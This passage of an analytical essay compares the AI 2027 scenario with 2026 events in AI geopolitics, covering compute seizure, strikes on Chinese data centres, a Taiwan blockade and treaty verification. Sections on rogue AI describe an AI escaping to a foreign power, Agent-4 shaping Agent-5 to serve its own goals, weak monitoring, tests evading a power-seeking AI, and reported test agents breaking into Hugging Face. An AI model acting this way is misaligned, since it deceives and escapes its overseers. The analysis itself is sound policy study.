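The US government has already threatened to use the DPA against a leading AI company, for a different purpose. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon refused to accept any restrictions. In February 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a statement that the Pentagon had threatened to invoke the DPA to remove the limits and to designate the company a supply-chain risk. He pointed out that the threats contradict each other, since one treats Claude as essential to national security and the other as a danger to it.

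The Pentagon chose the designation, and the courts have disagreed about it. In August a federal court in California found that one version was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Anthropic requested a rehearing on 13 October, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026).

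In AI 2027, the White House and the best lab are partners, and the DPA is a way to help that lab. The real dispute suggests that officials might support the company that accepts their terms most willingly, even if another has a better model. It also shows that a company can fight the government in court for most of a year. OpenBrain's rivals would need to delay a seizure by only a few months to make it pointless.

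### China's single site

The strike plan depends on how far China has centralised. In the scenario, the merger around DeepCent starts with companies sharing ideas and later takes in their best researchers, data and chips. The government builds a huge data centre at Tianwan, the world's largest nuclear power plant. By August 2027 the site has 60% of China's compute and draws 4 gigawatts. DeepCent uses another 15% elsewhere for less sensitive work. Its total share of China's compute is therefore 75%, somewhat less than the "almost all" in the chapter's main text, and OpenBrain's real advantage over DeepCent is about 2.7:1.

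Concentrating compute at Tianwan protects China from hackers but leaves it very exposed to missiles. The cyberattacks that the President orders on DeepCent in February do little damage because the site has cut its outside connections. Destroying the site would reduce China's share of the world's compute from 10% to 4%, giving OpenBrain a 5:1 advantage over the whole country. The seizure of data centres would achieve the same ratio against DeepCent's nominal 10%. But a strike on Tianwan would mean attacking the mainland of a nuclear-armed country, next to its nuclear reactors.

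None of this centralisation is visible yet. Traders on Manifold's *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026?*, a play-money prediction market, gave a 9% chance that the Chinese government would nationalise AI research by late 2026. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* puts models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba three to six months behind the American frontier in mid-2026. AI 2027 forecast that DeepCent would be about six months behind at that point, so Chinese companies have kept up at least as well as predicted without merging.

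Harms was unsure that China would nationalise its labs in 2026, because he thinks its leaders are comfortable following closely. If they did centralise, he would not be surprised to see China level or ahead by August 2027, with better algorithms making up for fewer chips. As things stand, the Pentagon has no single site to target. Chinese companies also use some compute outside China. Dean assumes they use about half of the compute outside the United States and China, much of it in Malaysia and Singapore. A licensing rule can cover those data centres, but bombing them would mean attacking a third country.

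### Sabotage as deterrence

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang also expect governments to consider such attacks. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), they argue that a state would sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance, starting with covert operations and cyberattacks and moving to physical strikes if those fail. They think this threat could keep the peace, because no government would make a bid that its rivals were prepared to sabotage.

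AI 2027 mostly reverses the threat. The United States, which leads, has a contingency plan to bomb China, while China, which has the stronger motive for sabotage, discusses theft and Taiwan. The scenario does not explain why China leaves American data centres alone, though OpenBrain's are spread across the country and would be harder to disable than Tianwan. Strike plans alone do not settle the outcome in either version. A threat deters only if the other side knows about it and believes it, and the fictional White House keeps its plan private.

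In March 2026, during the war with Iran, drone strikes damaged Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. These strikes are weak evidence for the scenario, because they came during an existing war, whereas an American strike on Tianwan could start one.

### What a blockade of Taiwan would do

The hawks in Beijing focus on Taiwan because TSMC, the island's largest chipmaker, still makes more than 80% of American AI chips in August 2027. China can't easily destroy the chips that US companies already have, but a blockade or invasion could stop most new ones from arriving.

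If American compute would otherwise grow by a factor of 2.25 in a year, Dean's rate for the world, losing four-fifths of the new chips would cut that factor to 1.25. But US companies start with seven times as much compute as China, so China would need more than three years to catch up even if its own compute kept growing by a factor of 2.25 a year. China's compute would grow more slowly than that, because many of the chips it smuggles or buys also come from Taiwan.

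Epoch AI also estimates that new chips take about a quarter to go into operation, so a blockade in August would begin to hurt around November, when OpenBrain already has Agent-5. The Taiwan option is therefore a poor response to an intelligence explosion that lasts months, but a much better one if AI takes several years to reach the same point. A commenter in the forum discussion *AI 2027 versus World War 2027* asks the team to redo its compute forecast for a world where the United States loses Taiwan's chips and neither side has a lead. By the calculation above, such a war would have to start years before August 2027 to leave neither side ahead.

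Harms thinks it "decently likely" that China will have at least blockaded Taiwan by August 2027. He imagines an invasion looming in October, with Trump backing off, and expects the disruption to delay systems like Agent-4. US intelligence agencies are less alarmed. In their annual threat assessment in March 2026, they judged that China's leaders did not plan to invade in 2027 and had no fixed timetable for unification. Xi has told his military to be able to win such a war by 2027, but that does not mean he has decided to attack. The assessment also does not rule out a blockade, which Harms expects to come first.

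### Is the lead worth fighting over?

These measures make sense only if a short lead in AI brings a decisive military advantage. Jon Lindsay, who studies cybersecurity and international affairs at Georgia Tech, rejects that idea in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (2025). He quotes the August chapter's questions about nuclear deterrence and "blind and defenseless" opponents, and calls the scenario a "speculative smorgasbord" of security fears. He argues that AI can help armies observe and strike, but that people must still decide what to fight for and what to risk. He adds that AI companies and defence contractors both profit from exaggerating the danger.

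The argument about judgement does not address hacking, the chapter's most concrete fear, because an AI could disable an opponent's networks even if people made every decision about the war. Lindsay's argument about incentives may even make the plot more believable, because it explains why officials would act on a fear that turned out to be wrong.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, disputes the hacking argument in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). He objects that in the scenario the leading AI's powers grow enormously while everyone else's defences barely improve. He expects cybersecurity to favour defenders in the end, since developers with a good enough AI can find the bugs in their software before releasing it. He is criticising the later part of the story, when Agent-5 and its successor outclass everyone. In August the gap is smaller, and China has a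 capable AI of its own to search for weaknesses.

Buterin accepts that an attacker with the only superhuman bug-finder will find many bugs in the short term. The danger in August therefore depends on whether China can repair its most important systems within DeepCent's lag of about two months. Neither he nor the AI 2027 team estimates how long the repairs would take.

He also concludes that if safety depends on other people having AIs nearly as strong as the leader's, concentrating compute in one company is dangerous even when that company is American. This counts against the seizure plan, because handing rivals' data centres to OpenBrain would weaken the labs best placed to defend against its AI if that AI turned against its owners.

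## Plans for a rogue AI and for an arms control treaty

The fictional government prepares for the possibility that OpenBrain's AI turns against its owners, but most officials think this unlikely, and the group assigned to it is much smaller than the one working on America's lead. Diplomats also consider an arms control treaty with China, but the rest of the government would rather widen America's lead.

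### An AI that changes sides

The intelligence agencies mainly fear that an AI will escape and seek protection from a foreign adversary. Defence officials worry less about what an escaped AI could do alone. In a footnote, the AI Futures Project compares the danger to the one Hernán Cortés posed after he escaped from the Aztec capital Tenochtitlán. He allied with Tlaxcala and other rival city-states, and eventually destroyed the city with mostly native armies.

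The idea also appears in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), which quotes a 2016 suggestion by Lukas Gloor that an AI could send its source code to foreign governments and promise to help them dominate the world. Gloor thought the best candidates would be governments with little to lose. China in August 2027 is not an ideal candidate, since it has its own AI programme and would have to trust a system that had just betrayed its makers.

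The officials have prepared for an AI that escapes, which AI 2027 treats as possible but not the most likely danger. In the scenario, Agent-4 gains power by staying in its data centres. It stays because someone would eventually notice if it left, and because OpenBrain is about to let it design the next system, Agent-5. It plans to make Agent-5 serve Agent-4's goals instead of the company's.

Their one concrete measure is an agreement with OpenBrain on an emergency shutdown system for any data centre where someone detects suspicious activity, so detection is the weak point. In September the company uses Agent-3 to monitor the more capable Agent-4, which also runs its cybersecurity. According to another footnote, if monitoring gets 1% of the company's compute, and the monitor uses a tenth as much compute as Agent-4, it could check only 0.01 ÷ 0.1 = 10% of Agent-4's computation. In one of the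 team's tabletop exercises, the US labs' safety tests missed a power-seeking AI because they mainly covered flagrant misbehaviour, which that AI avoided.

People must also agree to use the switch. The evidence against Agent-4 is circumstantial, and in the race ending the oversight committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4.

A shutdown system for OpenBrain's data centres would do little after an escape, because a model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Peter Barnett of MIRI notes this difference in *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. He cites RAND research on extreme countermeasures, such as electromagnetic pulses or shutting down the global internet, and doubts that even these would be enough.

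### The AI Kill Switch Act

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Rendall and colleagues cite reports on the incident as evidence that AIs knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward. That behavior is very different from seeking refuge with a foreign power.

Two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced a House bill that resembles the scenario's shutdown plan. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Commerce Department and the Director of National Intelligence. A company that defied an emergency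 order would face fines of up to $20 million a day.

The bill might not have covered the July breach that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill applies to systems that companies offer to others and excludes incidents during structured testing. The breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. The bill would also not cover Agent-4, because OpenBrain uses it only internally.

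Companies would have 15 days to report an incident. At its September multiplier of 50, OpenBrain would make 750 days, or about two years, of ordinary algorithmic progress in that time. A deadline that suits today's pace could leave officials dealing with a system that OpenBrain had already replaced.

In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats elected caucus chair on 18 November, wants Congress to pass it before the session ends.

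### Why the scenario expects Washington to refuse a treaty

The diplomats in AI 2027 first ask whether America and China could avoid nuclear war if AI threatened to undo nuclear deterrence. They also ask whether, if someone found evidence of a rogue AI, both countries could halt research until they understood it. They note that large data centres are hard to hide and that nuclear treaties offer a starting point. China, which is behind, approaches them about a deal without success. In October, officials and company leaders still consider a last-minute treaty too extreme and too unlikely to rely on.

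The refusal follows from what officials believe about their chances. To use invented numbers, suppose they value winning the race at 100, sharing the future with China at 60, and losing control of AI at 0. If America is sure to win unless it loses control, and the chance of losing control is r, racing is worth 100 × (1 − r). A treaty that removes this risk is better only if r is above 40%. Officials who think a rogue AI unlikely will keep racing. China expects to lose the race, so it would accept the treaty even if r were zero.

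China also has little to offer in return. The United States would lose its lead under a freeze. China could threaten to cut off Taiwan's chips, but a cutoff would work too slowly to change the outcome in a few months.

Rendall and his co-authors would dispute the numbers. They argue that a race carries two other serious risks, because America could lose it and it could start a war. If each has a 15% chance of happening and either outcome is worth nothing, racing is worth only 100 × 0.85 × 0.85 × (1 − r), or about 72 × (1 − r). A treaty is then better once r exceeds 17%. Washington's refusal therefore depends as much on its confidence that it can beat China without a war as on its view of AI.

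They also question whether China is in the race at all. They argue that China is not obviously talking or acting in public as if it wants to reach superintelligence first, although an American belief in a race could push it into one. This view conflicts with the forecast, in which China has merged its labs and stolen a model by August 2027. It fits the evidence from 2026 better, because the merger has not happened.

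Supporters of racing also make a safety argument. In 2024 the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that a healthy lead would let America slow down when it needed to and spend the time on making AI safe. In AI 2027's slowdown ending, OpenBrain uses its lead this way, but in the race ending its leaders decide that their two-month lead is too small to give up. Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner assumed both that Washington would care enough about safety to use the lead this way and that China would not start a war first.

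They would begin with cooperation on safety research, since no country benefits if a rival loses control of its AI. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing safety methods would help even if a treaty proved impossible, though it would not slow the race.

### What happened when people played it out

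Two of the AI 2027 team's tabletop exercises tested what happens when one government takes the danger much more seriously than the team expects. In the first, an alarmed and competent US administration led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible, and the humans won easily. China was happy to accept almost any deal that gave it a share of the future, because it would otherwise have lost the race.

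In the second game, China's government was the alarmed and competent one. It wanted to prevent both human extinction and American dominance, but the United States and its leading lab would not cooperate, and the AIs won easily. China could not even persuade economic partners such as Brazil to back its proposal, because those countries were afraid to oppose Washington. Kokotajlo thought China could have played more aggressively. The game also started only about nine months before superintelligence, which left China little time.

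These results agree with the scenario about who can make a treaty happen. But each comes from a single game, and the first was played on the assumption that the US government would change its mind, which a real treaty would require.

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on the three lead facilitators' experience of 43 games of *Intelligence Rising* between September 2020 and July 2024. Players who negotiated near the end, under time pressure, usually failed to find terms that satisfied both states. Players often broke hasty agreements, and cyber or military conflict followed. The best outcomes came when players recognised the problem early, built trust over years and agreed on strict verification.

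Even the few agreements to slow down or develop AI jointly were often broken. In some games, the facilitator asked each party privately whether it would comply, and made cheating harder if the players had put more work into verification. At least one team with substantial research capacity usually cheated.

The facilitators also came to see guaranteed autonomy for both democratic and non-democratic governments as critical to success. The fictional diplomats don't discuss such a guarantee, although both sides are racing because they fear domination. These findings are based on the facilitators' recollections of the games.

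### What inspectors would have to check

Barnett says a verifiable limit on AI would require governments to ban training runs above a set amount of compute and move all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres. They would also track new chips from the factory, monitor how installed chips are used, and restrict research that makes powerful AI cheaper to train. Each country would have to let others check its compliance.

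Inspectors verifying a treaty in August 2027 could find the data centres fairly easily. China has concentrated its programme at Tianwan, which makes it easier to inspect and to bomb. Verification would still be hard because the dangerous systems already exist. Barnett argues that once a model can automate AI research, inspectors must also monitor how people run it, and running a model takes far fewer chips than training one. A government also cannot prove that it has deleted every copy of a model, so China could not show that it had erased the stolen Agent-2, nor could OpenBrain show that it had erased Agent-3.

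A limit on training compute would also go out of date quickly. If human researchers halve the compute needed to train a given model every year, a multiplier of 25 would halve it every 14.6 days, so after 73 days a developer could train the same model with about one thirty-second of the compute. Any treaty in August would have to stop AI systems from doing AI research, or its compute limit would restrict very little by October.

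A cruder option is for governments to switch off their AI chips and let a rival's inspectors confirm it. Barnett considers this a last resort because it gives up the economic benefits of AI systems already in use. But it would suit an emergency in the scenario, since OpenBrain's research speed depends on running hundreds of thousands of copies of its AI in large data centres. A few hidden chips could preserve a model but would be too few to sustain an intelligence explosion.

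Barnett rates a state's refusal of inspections as reversible. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive nuclear inspections under the START treaties despite deep mistrust. He rates algorithmic progress and the creation of a dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse. If he is right, the fictional White House can change its mind about a treaty later in 2027, but a treaty will by then be much harder to verify.

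Barnett's plan follows the draft treaty in Scher and colleagues' *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They call the treaty's numerical limits guesses that need further study. They also suggest leaving many details out of the treaty, as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty left inspection arrangements to each country and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

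### The authors' own plan

In July 2026 most of the AI 2027 team published *AI 2040*, a second scenario, about what governments should do (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026). The team stresses that its "Plan A" is a recommendation, not a prediction, though they think it "plausible enough to aim for". In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race and delay superintelligence, which would otherwise have arrived in 2030, until 2040.

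The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a plan that relies on making all AI research public. Governments can then see what is happening and enforce limits, and dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. The plan also includes "mutually assured compute destruction", in which countries deliberately leave their data centres open to attack by the other side. Chinese data centres go to Canada and American ones to Mongolia.

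Plan A differs most from the draft treaty in how it handles research. Scher and colleagues would restrict work that makes powerful AI cheaper, which means keeping track of researchers. Plan A would publish that work, which removes the advantage of a secret breakthrough but also gives any hidden project the best available methods.

The plan therefore calls for declarations and monitoring equipment covering about 99% of the world's AI compute. The last few per cent matter because the less compute a cheater can hide, the longer training would take. In AI 2027, OpenBrain has 20% of the world's compute in August. A cheater with a hidden 10% would need about twice as long as OpenBrain to train the same model, and one with a hidden 1% would need about 20 times as long. Better algorithms would shorten both times.

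### Friedman's objection

The blogger Dave Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that Plan A solves the wrong problem, because inspectors can detect cheating but cannot make a deal acceptable to both the United States and China. The two countries may both fear a rogue AI and still disagree about who stays ahead. Plan A attracts China by giving it access to American algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions Washington is least likely to make. Beijing would see a deal that preserved America's lead as containment.

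He also doubts that alarm alone would give governments the powers they need. An American president would need Congress, the courts and private companies to cooperate, and the Chinese Communist Party would have to open sensitive research to outsiders. Chinese leaders might fully understand the danger and still prefer weaker AI that they control.

Friedman cites the project's own assessment that many of the verification systems it needs do not exist yet, and that core work has not started or is behind schedule. He reports that individual authors give the plan a 3–15% chance of happening, and that in their analysis the chance of collapse or serious damage within ten years is about 48%. Together, those estimates imply a 2–8% chance that governments adopt the agreement and it holds up for a decade.

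The scenario anticipates part of this criticism. It says most AI policy proposals prove unworkable when someone writes out in detail how they would succeed, and it asks critics to compare Plan A with other existing plans. This is a fair defence of publishing a plan that is unlikely to succeed, but neither it nor the exercise in which a US-led pause succeeded explains why Washington would give up its lead. The exercise does weaken one of Friedman's points, because the players representing China accepted terms less generous than equality.

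A reader, Csaba Tóth, raised another political problem in the comments on the announcement by Kokotajlo and colleagues. Plan A leaves the AI companies in private hands, but Tóth argued that if a president believed superintelligence was dangerous enough to justify a deal with China, the government would probably take over the companies too.

Friedman would start smaller, with crisis hotlines, advance notifications, shared tests for specific dangers and limited inspections of declared civilian sites. These measures would not stop an intelligence explosion, but governments could adopt them without first settling who leads.

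### What governments agreed in 2026

US-China diplomacy in 2026 looks more like Friedman's list than like Plan A. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that American and Chinese teams discussed AI during economic and trade talks shortly before Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September. According to Stan's *'Always under human control'* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries could continue the dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI.

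The governments then announced a regular dialogue on the "risks and benefits" of AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which scheduled the next exchange for November. The White House said the leaders had agreed on the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, but the Chinese text still calls the technology AI.

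This is more contact with China than AI 2027 forecasts for August 2027. But neither country has to give up its position in the race to talk about risks, and the announced terms include no limits on compute and no inspections. The incident channel could help with the diplomats' question about a rogue AI, because either government could use it to warn the other. It would be least reliable in the case the intelligence agencies fear, where the government being warned might already be sheltering the AI.

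Governments have also spent years at the United Nations in Geneva discussing autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. Rules on these weapons would not limit AI research or the data centres behind it, so OpenBrain could comply and still build Agent-4.
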